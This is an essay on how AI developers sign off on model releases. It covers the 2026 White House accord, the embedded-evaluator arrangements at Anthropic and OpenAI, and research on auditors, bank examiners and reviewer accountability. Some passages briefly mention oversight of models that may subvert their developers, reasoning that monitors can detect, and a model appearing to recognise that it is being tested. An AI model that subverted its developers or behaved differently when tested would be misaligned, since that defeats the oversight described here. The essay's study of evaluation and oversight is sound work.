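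Eleven days later, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

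The accord is far less specific than the letter about outside assessment. The companies agreed to work with an evaluator on whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That is narrower than asking whether a model is safe enough to release, because a monitor can work as intended on a model that nobody should have approved. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't establish a common auditor appointed by the government or a single testing method. The most useful part for safety sign-off may be the fourth layer, under which the board committee receives reports from the outside evaluators as well as the company's own teams, so directors would have a second account to compare with management's.

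### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Before making these promises, OpenAI ran a small trial. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to the company from July 21 to August 11, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that the company had a right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so an outside reader could not judge how much was missing. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

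Publication was also the hard part of the negotiations that followed. Reuters's sources said that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and the parties discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic's position had softened by October 8.

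On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

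METR is the only evaluator with such terms. Anthropic is building three tiers for evaluators. In the lowest, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. The top tier adds access close to an employee's.

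It isn't quite clear whether METR can see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. These are off limits in CNA's longer report, but its shorter one treats them as subjects that Anthropic may redact from what METR publishes. The difference matters most for architecture. If a design change made a model's reasoning harder to read, for example, an evaluator who knew about the change could allow for it even if she couldn't describe it in public.

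OpenAI announced its own arrangements with Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR on November 16. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or work against their developers. Transluce builds methods for examining AI systems and their evaluations. Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside a model as it works. The terms differ so much that treating the arrangements as one programme is misleading.

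| Arrangement | Staff | Length | What evaluators can see | Contact with employees | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | 2 | 3 weeks | Internal code and documentation, with an escort | Some technical staff | Broad summary; evaluators could not disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | No end date announced | Roughly what internal risk assessors see | Staff encouraged to share | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
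| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, checkpoints, code and training data, for four agreed claims | Staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI can redact supporting evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Checkpoints and records of one large training run | Not specified | After redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not stated | 6 weeks | Alignment tests, their results and safety case documents | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Nothing about models that are only in internal use |
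| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | "Deep access" to models and systems | Embedded researchers; terms not specified | General findings; mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has six people inside OpenAI and METR has six inside Anthropic, but the two teams cover different things. Apollo's team is there to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR's team can also write about Anthropic's incidents and practices. Anthropic's reviewers must therefore expect that METR may question how they handled a particular decision, while OpenAI's reviewers can mostly expect questions about models and tests.

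Apollo's terms strictly limit its conversations with OpenAI staff. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Suppose an engineer who isn't on the list thinks a safeguards report exaggerated a test result. If she contacts Apollo, its researchers have to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance with her. She would know this and would probably keep quiet. An engineer at Anthropic with the same concern could in principle walk over to a METR researcher's desk.

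Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is arguably reasonable, since people inside large companies often pass on things that turn out to be wrong. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't easily check that promise, because it would have to judge the reasons for withholding something it hasn't seen.

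### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Many AI safety researchers thought that it hadn't. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, called the four organisations good choices and was glad that the work was happening at all, but found the access "nothing like employee level". The evaluators are there for short pilots, they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. His most important objection for sign-off is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. (Transluce and OpenAI do intend a second assessment in early 2027 that would include how test results inform releases.)

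Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that outsiders discover what they have missed through such conversations. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and often approve individual team members. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

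OpenAI responded that this is a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to people outside the approved list. OpenAI also acknowledged in its announcement that METR's assessment was narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

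The critics are right about the pledge. No employee with comparable duties works without Slack and may talk only to approved colleagues. The reply about standards is also rather weak, because the evaluators had published their minimum conditions two months earlier and Anthropic had shown a month earlier that a competitor could accept much broader terms. But narrow assessments have advantages. Apollo's four claims are specific enough that someone could show one to be false, whereas a team with unrestricted access to a company could spend months reading and produce only general impressions. OpenAI may well learn a good deal about its models from its arrangement, but the arrangement does much less to make the people who approve those models answer for their judgment.

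### Who picks and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, and this may matter more than any clause about redactions. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where heavily polluting plants must commission an outside environmental audit every year. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change those terms for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

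These plants received randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings were paid more.

Under the usual terms, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new terms, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. Firms that worked under both sets of terms reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest auditors. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

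The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeated measurements. Those measurements are also the hardest part to copy, because nobody can measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon the way a technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions. A developer could still have a second group rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests, which would catch careless work but not bad judgment about what to test.

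METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though developers have given it access and free use of their models. According to its *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A developer therefore can't punish METR by withholding a fee, but it can decline to invite METR back. Because METR exists to study the most advanced models, losing access might hurt it nearly as much as losing a client hurts an auditor.

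Goodfire's position is more doubtful. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks the collaboration looks a lot like contract work. The work may be valuable, but its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, which makes Goodfire more like a supplier than an audience.

The open letter deals with only part of the problem that the Gujarat trial identified. Its conditions include secure funding and bans on conflicting business and on payments tied to findings, but each company would still choose its evaluators. Honest evaluators can differ a lot in what they look for, and a company that knows two of them can pick the one whose focus it finds more comfortable.

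### What examiners inside banks notice

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. The two look alike day to day, but the reviewers' powers are almost opposite. A bank can't choose its examiners, remove them or limit them to approved staff, and their agency can order the bank to change what it does. However, the examiners normally have to keep their findings confidential. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can publish its findings, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything.

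Research suggests that close supervision makes banks safer. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) used the fact that the Federal Reserve pays extra attention to the largest banks in each of its districts, so two banks of the same size can receive different amounts of attention. The banks that received more attention held less risky loans and were less volatile, and they grew as fast and were as profitable as similar banks elsewhere. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) studied the distance between banks and their supervisors. After a regulator closed local offices, the banks those offices had supervised borrowed more and became more likely to fail. Neither study isolates the effect of examiners working inside the bank, though both suggest that attentive examiners find real problems.

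But examiners can work inside a bank for years and still miss its most dangerous activity. Around 65 examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency worked on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its chief investment office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013) found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* that the bank had left the portfolio's results out of its regular reports to the examiners, who learned from the press how large the positions were. The subcommittee also blamed the agency for not following up when reports were missing and when the bank breached risk limits.

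In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that a six-person team overseeing an AI developer would spend most of its capacity just keeping up with the material it receives. This is his opinion, but one earlier investigation supports it. According to Mother Jones, the three outside researchers who examined OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Evaluators with wide access can therefore still depend on the company to tell them where to look.

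Examiners can also become too close to the people they examine. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to study how it supervised banks. The *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), which he wrote with Christopher McCurdy, described supervisors who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up inside their own institution. American regulators now limit how long a lead examiner can stay at one large bank. Anthropic and METR have not announced such a limit. They may not need one for a while, since a new evaluator's bigger problem is learning how the company works.

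An examiner's rating also depends on which agency sent the examiner. State and federal agencies take turns examining many American banks, on a schedule the banks do not control. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners. The state agencies seemed to give more weight to the local economy. If two public agencies can judge the same banks so differently under the same rating system, AI developers' evaluators will surely differ too, so it is worth having more than one.

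### Regulators and the public

A regulator has powers that invited evaluators lack, but it currently sees much less of a developer's decisions. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. An official who reads a summary months after a model went into internal use can't do much to test the judgment behind it. A reviewer will also probably deal with the regulator mainly through the company's lawyers. They will want her memo to meet the legal requirements and contain nothing that could embarrass the company in court, which may make her write more carefully without improving her thinking.

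The public sees the least and usually looks last. People outside the company can't check a claim about an unreleased model, and most wouldn't understand the tests. Their views differ so much that no reviewer could please them all, which makes them resemble an audience with unknown views. But a reviewer can guess which headline would hurt her most, and if she writes to avoid it, she is conforming to an audience just as surely as if she wrote to please the vice-president. The public is more useful as a backstop. METR's right to question Anthropic's redactions, for example, would be worth very little if nobody outside were paying attention.

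### Which audiences to combine

| Audience | Views known in advance? | Sees and understands | Power over reviewers | When it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes | Sees everything; needs help with technical detail | Pay, promotion, dismissal | Before |
| Board committee | Partly | Sees what management sends; limited expertise | Indirect, through the chief executive | Often afterwards |
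| Colleagues | Yes on the same team, less so elsewhere | Most expert | Reputation | Before |
| Embedded evaluators | Partly, from what they publish | Expert; access depends on the contract | Published criticism | During and after |
| Regulator | Partly, from its rules | Summaries, unless it demands more | Indirect, through penalties on the company | Mostly afterwards |
| Public | Too varied to know | Only what the company or evaluators publish | Reputation, and only if it knows who they are | Afterwards |

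The chief executive is well placed to judge whether a recommendation is clear enough to act on, and colleagues are good at finding errors in the tests. Embedded evaluators can question what everyone inside the company takes for granted. A board committee can make the chief executive listen to the reviewers, and a regulator can make the whole company listen. The public can deter any of them from hiding a finding.

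The most valuable combination is probably a board committee with embedded evaluators who report to it directly. The committee can obtain a delay but may not know when to ask for one, and the evaluators, who can't obtain a delay themselves, may be able to tell it. The open letter asks for this channel and the accord points towards it. The channel can improve sign-off only if the evaluators raise their questions before the decision. METR's reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, came out on October 20 and November 5. Reports published months later can still make reviewers more careful about the next model.

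A developer could easily have reviewers answer to colleagues from another part of the company as well. It could tell reviewers at the start that one of several people will question them, perhaps a cyber specialist, an embedded evaluator or a director, and pick that person at random only after the reviewers have submitted their recommendation. No AI developer seems to have tried this, but it follows fairly directly from the experiments on unknown audiences. It would also help with the problem that reviewers learn their executives' views over time.

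This leaves open who picks the evaluator. In principle, a regulator could assign evaluators from an approved pool, as in Gujarat, and guarantee their access by law. The evaluators would supply expertise that the regulator lacks, and they would not need a developer's invitation. But a government could choose the pool badly or for political reasons, and the accord's signatories did not agree to such a system.

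Developers could take a smaller step without waiting for a law. Since 2002, American law has made the audit committee of a listed company's board, rather than its management, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the financial auditor. An AI developer could likewise let its safety committee choose the embedded evaluators and decide whether to reappoint them. The executives whose decisions the evaluators examine would then no longer control their reappointment. This would still fall well short of the terms in Gujarat, because the company would be choosing its own examiner.

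## Choosing whether reviewers answer for their reasoning or for results

Process accountability means answering for the reasoning behind a judgment, and outcome accountability means answering for its result. Suppose a reviewer approves a model with a filter against malware requests, and six months later criminals use the model to break into a hospital's network. Under pure process accountability, the people she answers to would ask whether she had looked at the right tests and weighed them sensibly, and they would ask the same if nothing had gone wrong. Under pure outcome accountability, they would count the break-in against her however well she had reasoned.

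Psychologists have mostly advised organisations to judge people on how they make decisions rather than on the results. The experiments behind that advice are less convincing than they first appear. But there is a separate and stronger reason to follow it in safety sign-off, because disasters are too rare for anyone to tell from results which reviewers are good.

### The experiments behind the usual advice

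In two experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), people estimated probabilities about other people's attitudes. Some expected an interview about how they made their estimates, while others could win a bonus for accuracy. In the first experiment, answering for their reasoning improved people's calibration: things they called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. In the second, it improved their discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to true things than to false ones. But it did not improve overall accuracy in either experiment, as Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen point out in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (2017).

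In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw compared several ways of getting people to stop putting money into a failing project. The three that worked best were making bad results less threatening to the decision-maker, setting minimum targets in advance that would force a change of course if missed, and judging people on how they decided instead of how the project turned out. People who answered for outcomes tended to invest even more in the failing project.

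This result would matter a lot for a reviewer who has to reconsider a model she approved last month, but it may not be real. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. They followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found that neither form of accountability had an effect. They then tried a stronger version of accountability on more people and again found no effect.

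So a developer shouldn't count on process accountability to stop reviewers from defending their earlier approvals. The replication didn't test minimum targets, but they take so little effort to set that they are worth using anyway. For example, a reviewer could write before release that she will recommend withdrawing the model if outsiders get past its filter more than five times in a month.

Most of these experiments also compared the two forms of accountability unevenly. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) note in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that people who answered for process usually expected an interview, whereas people who answered for outcomes often had only the chance of a bonus. An interview suggests that somebody values your opinion, so some of the apparent advantage of process accountability may come from being treated with respect. A board committee could treat reviewers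 with respect whether it asks about their reasoning or their results.

### Complicated judgments

Process accountability may also help only with certain tasks. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people combined several pieces of information into one judgment. People who answered for process did better than people who answered for outcomes when each piece of information added to the total, but not when the pieces interacted.

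The dangers of AI models often interact. A model that can find software flaws, write working exploits and act for hours without help is far more dangerous than a model with only two of these abilities. De Langhe and his co-authors think that process accountability improves step-by-step analysis but not judgment of a case as a whole. If so, it would help reviewers least in assessing such combinations of abilities, which should be their main concern.

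Hoffmann and colleagues compared process accountability with no accountability and found that it made no difference to accuracy, even in simple tasks. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate from pictures how toxic bugs were, using four interacting clues such as leg length and the number of spots on the back. Everyone made 250 practice estimates and learned the right answer after each one. People in one group also had to explain 20 of their estimates, chosen at random, well enough for someone else to reproduce them.

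When the participants later judged new bugs, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 50 was 6.2 points for those who had explained their estimates and 5.5 for those who hadn't. A second experiment, with 110 people, used clues whose effects could be added together, which should have favoured process accountability. The typical error was 6.2 for those who explained and 5.8 for those who didn't. Neither gap was big enough to show that explaining did harm, but there was no sign that it helped. Explaining only made people slightly less confident immediately afterwards.

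People who gave fuller explanations were also hardly more accurate than the others. A board committee that judges reviewers by their memos may therefore just reward the ones who write well. However, the participants seldom had to explain themselves, and everyone earned money for accuracy, so even the comparison group had a mild form of outcome accountability. A reviewer who expects an hour of questions from an expert has much more reason to reconsider a judgment than these participants had.

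### Forecasters over ten months

The largest experiment favours outcome accountability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues studied 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015. The forecasters estimated the probability of events such as Russia annexing more Ukrainian territory or North Korea testing a long-range missile by a certain date, and they could change their forecasts at any time. All received the same 90 minutes of training in methods that had improved accuracy in earlier tournaments.

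The researchers randomly assigned the forecasters to three groups. The outcome group answered only for accuracy, the process group answered only for the quality of its methods and explanations, and the hybrid group answered for both equally. Half of a process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in previous years, such as updating forecasts often, and half from other forecasters' ratings of the person's written explanations.

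| Group | Error of the group's average forecast (0 is perfect, 2 is worst) | How often an explanation changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Individuals in the outcome and process groups did about equally well on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group did better on later ones. An afternoon-long experiment would not have shown this difference. The process group, however, wrote the most persuasive explanations. When readers changed their forecasts after reading an explanation, the new forecast was more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group the writer was in. Explanations matter in sign-off because someone other than the reviewer makes the decision.

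The hybrid group came close to the best on both measures, which is the strongest experimental support for combining the two forms of accountability. But an average of three of these forecasters' questions resolved each month, so they regularly found out whether they had been right, an advantage safety reviewers lack. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not help with highly random tasks and sometimes made performance worse. That finding is relevant to safety reviews because whether an approval leads to a disaster is also highly random.

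### Why a clean record says little

Suppose two reviewers approve 20 models each. Each approval has a 2% chance of leading to a serious incident if the better reviewer made it, and a 4% chance if the worse one did. If the approvals are independent, the better reviewer has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of having no serious incidents, and the worse reviewer has about a 44% chance (0.96²⁰).

A clean record therefore favours the better reviewer by only about 1.5 to 1. If the board initially thought a reviewer was equally likely to be either of them, 20 clean approvals should raise its confidence that she is the better one from 50% to 60%. She would need about 112 clean approvals for the record to favour her by 10 to 1. At ten a year, that would take more than eleven years, by which time she would be reviewing very different models.

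A single incident isn't much more informative. The better reviewer has about a one-in-three chance of at least one incident in her 20 approvals. The worse reviewer is less than 1.4 times as likely as the better one to have exactly one. A company that dismissed reviewers after their first incident would lose many of its better ones.

The real situation is worse than this calculation suggests because approvals are not independent. If one monitoring system protects all 20 models, they may have clean records only because nobody has yet found the flaw in it. And if a reviewer stops a model from leaving the company, there is no release outcome to check that decision against. Tetlock and Mellers also point out that it is easy to be right about very rare events by always giving the same answer, such as predicting no rain every summer day in Phoenix, Arizona. A reviewer who approves everything could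 likewise have an excellent record for years.

Paying reviewers for results would make their pay depend partly on luck. Tetlock and Mellers use a simple economic model in which an employee's output is *y* = *a* + *e*, where *a* is her effort and *e* is luck, and her pay is *w* = *s* + *by*, where *s* is a fixed salary and *b* is the rate at which output raises her pay. The more luck matters, the more employees prefer *b* to be zero. Suppose a developer promises each of our two reviewers $50,000 for a clean record over 20 approvals. The better one can expect about $33,000 and the worse one about $22,000. Halving the danger of every approval is worth only about $11,000 to a reviewer, and she could earn the bonus more easily by finding a way to review only minor updates.

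Near misses are more common than disasters, and process accountability may help people take them seriously. In the experiments in Markman and Tetlock's *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, people who answered for their process distinguished clear wins from wins they had nearly lost more sharply than people who answered only for results. If a filter fails and an engineer happens to notice the misuse the same afternoon, a reviewer who answers only for results can count that as a success, but one who answers for her reasoning has to explain why she expected the filter to hold.

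### Following the procedure and no longer thinking

The main danger of process accountability is that people follow the procedure and then stop thinking. Laboratory experiments probably understate this danger because participants in most of them did not know what their evaluators considered a good process. Patil and colleagues argue that this uncertainty helps explain why participants thought so carefully, since they had to find reasons that almost anyone would accept. In a company, everyone knows the approved procedure, and following it is the easiest way to look responsible, so a reviewer can conform to it just as she might conform to a known opinion.

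Suppose the procedure requires six cyber tests and a new model passes all of them. While reading the transcripts, the reviewer notices that the model sometimes seems to recognise that it is being tested. None of the six tests covers this. If she raises it, she will have to work out what it means, defend a method nobody has approved and perhaps delay the launch. If she says nothing and the model later causes harm, she can truthfully say that she did everything the procedure required.

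The American intelligence agencies' 2007 standards for analysts focused heavily on process. The eight items included describing the quality of sources and using logical argument. Accurate judgment came last, with a caveat that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish. Tetlock and Mellers warn that such a system can turn into ritual, with employees spending their effort on convincing superiors that their analysis is rigorous.

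Something like this may have happened even in the forecasting tournament, although the researchers told forecasters to judge for themselves which methods suited a question. In all three groups, forecasters who reported more frequent use of the methods from their training were more accurate. But the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use those methods, was the least accurate. The methods seem to have been good, so the problem may have been rewarding people for using them.

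Answering for results gives people a reason to depart from a procedure that no longer works. Chang and colleagues cite a flight simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which outcome accountability made people better at improvising when conditions changed. But people who answer for results can also depart from good procedures. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen found in 1986 that people who answered for accuracy were less likely to use a formula the experimenters had given them. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, treat excessive conformity and excessive deviation as separate errors. A reviewer who believes she can recognise a safe model after talking to it for an afternoon might skip a tedious test ten times without harm and conclude that she was right to skip it.

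A developer could reduce the first error without encouraging the second by keeping the required tests and adding a question that reviewers can't answer by citing a test result. For instance, it could ask each reviewer to name the danger that the required tests are most likely to miss and say what she did about it. This wouldn't be enough by itself, since people can learn to treat any form as a formality. It would help if reviewers also had to make a claim that could soon be proved wrong.

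### Forecasts of nearer events

In a mixed scheme, reviewers would answer for their reasoning and also make forecasts that can be checked within a few months. A reviewer might give the probability that someone outside the company will break a particular safeguard within 90 days of release. She might also forecast whether the monitoring system will catch at least 95 of 100 planted attacks in its next test, or whether the company will have to restrict the model before the quarter ends.

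The best questions for a reviewer to forecast are about the claims her recommendation depends on. If she recommends release because a filter will stop most malware requests, she should forecast how well the filter will perform. If her forecast turns out badly wrong, the people she answers to can ask her about a specific error, and she has a reason to reconsider the approval before anyone gets hurt.

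Chang and colleagues graded their forecasters with the Brier score, which would work here too. Each possible result counts as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the forecast probabilities. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2.

Suppose one reviewer gives a 70% chance that someone will break the filter within 90 days, and her colleague gives a 20% chance. Someone breaks it on day 40, so her score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18 and his is (1 − 0.2)² + (0 − 0.8)² = 1.28, where lower is better. If the filter had held, he would have had the better score.

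| Forecast that the filter breaks | Score if it breaks | Score if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 1.28 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Brier score, where lower is better, gives people a reason to be honest. A reviewer who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.42 if she says so. If she hedges by saying 50%, she can expect 0.50, and if she exaggerates by saying 100%, she can expect 0.60.

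One forecast is weak evidence of a reviewer's skill, since unlikely events sometimes happen. But forecasts accumulate much faster than disasters, and a reviewer could make 20 over four or five releases. Suppose half the events being forecast have an 80% chance of happening and half have a 20% chance. One reviewer can tell which are which, while another says 50% every time. After 20 independent forecasts, the first would have the better score about 91% of the time. This difference in skill is larger than the one between the two reviewers in the earlier calculation, so the comparison somewhat favors forecasts.

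### Keeping the forecasts honest and useful

People who answer for results often find ways to improve the numbers without improving the work. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers delivered steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance, at a cost to the company. A reviewer could similarly choose easy questions, or insist that a successful attack on her filter was too minor to count.

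Someone other than the reviewers should write the forecasting questions, and all the reviewers of a model should answer the same ones. The questions need precise terms. "Someone breaks the filter" could mean that one clever user got one forbidden answer, or that a method which works on nearly every request is circulating online. An embedded evaluator or a colleague from another team could decide afterwards what happened. Reviewers should also submit their forecasts separately before discussing them, so that each score reflects one person's judgment.

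A good forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it. If a reviewer gives a 70% chance that the filter will break, the developer may strengthen the filter, which may then hold. It would be unfair to grade her original forecast against that result. The developer could cancel the question and ask a new one about the stronger filter. It could also ask about outcomes it will observe whether or not it releases the model, such as whether internal testers break the filter within two weeks. A reviewer who recommends refusal would then also have some results to answer for.

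The most serious objection is that someone who is good at predicting filter failures may be bad at judging catastrophic risk. According to Tetlock and Mellers, people who forecast well in one political context are only slightly more likely to do so in another. They also warn that the methods that work best for short-term events may not be the best for rare upheavals. A good Brier score is therefore a poor reason to trust a reviewer's view that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. It is better evidence about the narrower claims in her recommendation, and about whether events she considers 70% likely happen roughly 70% of the time.

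For this reason, reasoning should probably count for more than forecasts in a reviewer's evaluation. The tournament's hybrid group gave them equal weight, but Chang and colleagues tested no other split and think the right one depends on the people and the task. Some banks let traders profit from good results only within set risk limits, and a trader who makes a lot of money by breaking those limits can lose their job. A similar rule might suit AI developers better than a fixed split. A reviewer who skipped a required test would then get no credit for an accurate forecast. For the first year or two, a developer should keep the scores out of pay and promotion, since there would be too few forecasts to separate skill from luck.

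## Deciding whether to name the people who sign

A developer that scores its reviewers' forecasts has to record who made each one, but it can choose who else learns the reviewers' names. Naming them more widely might make them work harder. When a safety group approves a model collectively, each member can assume that somebody else looked into a worrying test result, and none of them has to defend the approval alone.

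But a reviewer whose name is on an approval may try harder to protect herself. She might order tests that add nothing, or word her doubts so vaguely that they fit any outcome. If the model later does harm, her employer could blame her for safeguards she never controlled. People who expect this may refuse to review at all, especially the most respected experts, who have the most to lose.

### Signed reviews at medical journals

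The closest experiments were done at medical journals, where reviewers assess other people's work and recommend what to do with it, and then an editor decides. The editor knows who the reviewers are even when the authors don't, so these experiments tested the effect of revealing reviewers' names to more people, as an AI developer would do by naming the people who sign.

For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a journal had already accepted, planted eight weaknesses in it and sent it to 420 reviewers. They asked some of the reviewers to sign their reports. The 221 reports they got back mentioned two of the weaknesses on average. The two groups that signed averaged 1.7 and 1.8, while anonymous reviewers averaged around 2. Differences this small could easily be chance.

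van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, invited two reviewers for each of 125 papers sent to the BMJ. They asked one of each pair, chosen at random, to let the authors learn their name. Of the people they asked, 35% declined to review, compared with 23% of the others, though the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 24 percentage points. Among those who did review, naming made no real difference to the time they took or to the quality of their work. Editors scored named reviewers at 3.09 out of 5 and anonymous ones at 3.06.

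The BMJ later tested a much larger audience. In *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers*, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) waited until reviewers had agreed to assess a paper, then told about half of them, chosen at random, that anyone might read their signed report online. These reviewers spent an average of 182 minutes on their reviews, compared with 157 for the rest, but their reviews were no better.

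More than half of the people the BMJ approached for this trial declined. Everyone who took part had been willing to risk publication, so the main result may not hold for people who dislike the idea. The refusal rate doesn't measure how many people public naming drives away, because people declined before learning which group they would be in, and the journal had no normal refusal rate to compare it with.

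It isn't clear how reviewers spent the extra 25 minutes. A reviewer who expects more readers might check a calculation again or just soften her sentences. *The academic impact of Open Science* describes a small survey in which most of the 12 reviewers thought they would write blander and more cautious reviews if they were not anonymous.

A trial by Walsh and colleagues was more favourable to signing. According to *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review*, 76% of reviewers agreed to sign, and the signed reviews were better and more courteous. They also took longer and more often recommended publication. In both BMJ trials, named reviewers also recommended publication more often, by four or five percentage points, although either difference could be due to chance.

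This possible leniency matters for safety sign-off because the team that built the model takes the author's place. Over nearly five years, the BMJ invited reviewers and authors to report any harm from its open policy, and it received one report. But its reviewers came from a large field and might never meet the people they criticised, whereas a reviewer at an AI developer regularly sees the model's builders and may need their help with her next test.

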